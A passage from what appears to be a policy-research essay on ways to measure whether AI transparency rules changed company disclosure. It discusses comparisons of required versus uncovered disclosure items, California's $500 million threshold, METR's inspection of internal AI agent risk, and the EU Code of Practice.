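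Comparing the change in disclosure of required items with the change in disclosure of uncovered items removes the influence of anything that affected both equally, such as a general shift towards secrecy. The comparison would overstate the effect if companies disclosed the required items in place of others, so a researcher would also need to check whether disclosure of the uncovered items had fallen.

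Another possible comparison is between developers just above California's $500 million revenue threshold and those just below it, but it would be hard to draw conclusions from. Economists often use such cutoffs in larger industries, because companies on either side should otherwise be much alike. Here, so few companies train models above 10²⁶ operations that only one or two may be near the threshold, and a company could delay revenue to stay below it.

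Repeated inspection by the same outsiders would be more useful for practices that companies don't publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that, apart from the exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. All four companies took part voluntarily, but METR could ask them the same questions again after the Illinois audits begin.

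In 2025, Stelling, Yang and colleagues compared the EU's draft Code with company practice, which provides part of the baseline for the EU. Repeating the comparison now, with signatories separated from companies that refused to sign, such as Meta, would show which practices spread after the Code and whether they spread faster among signatories.
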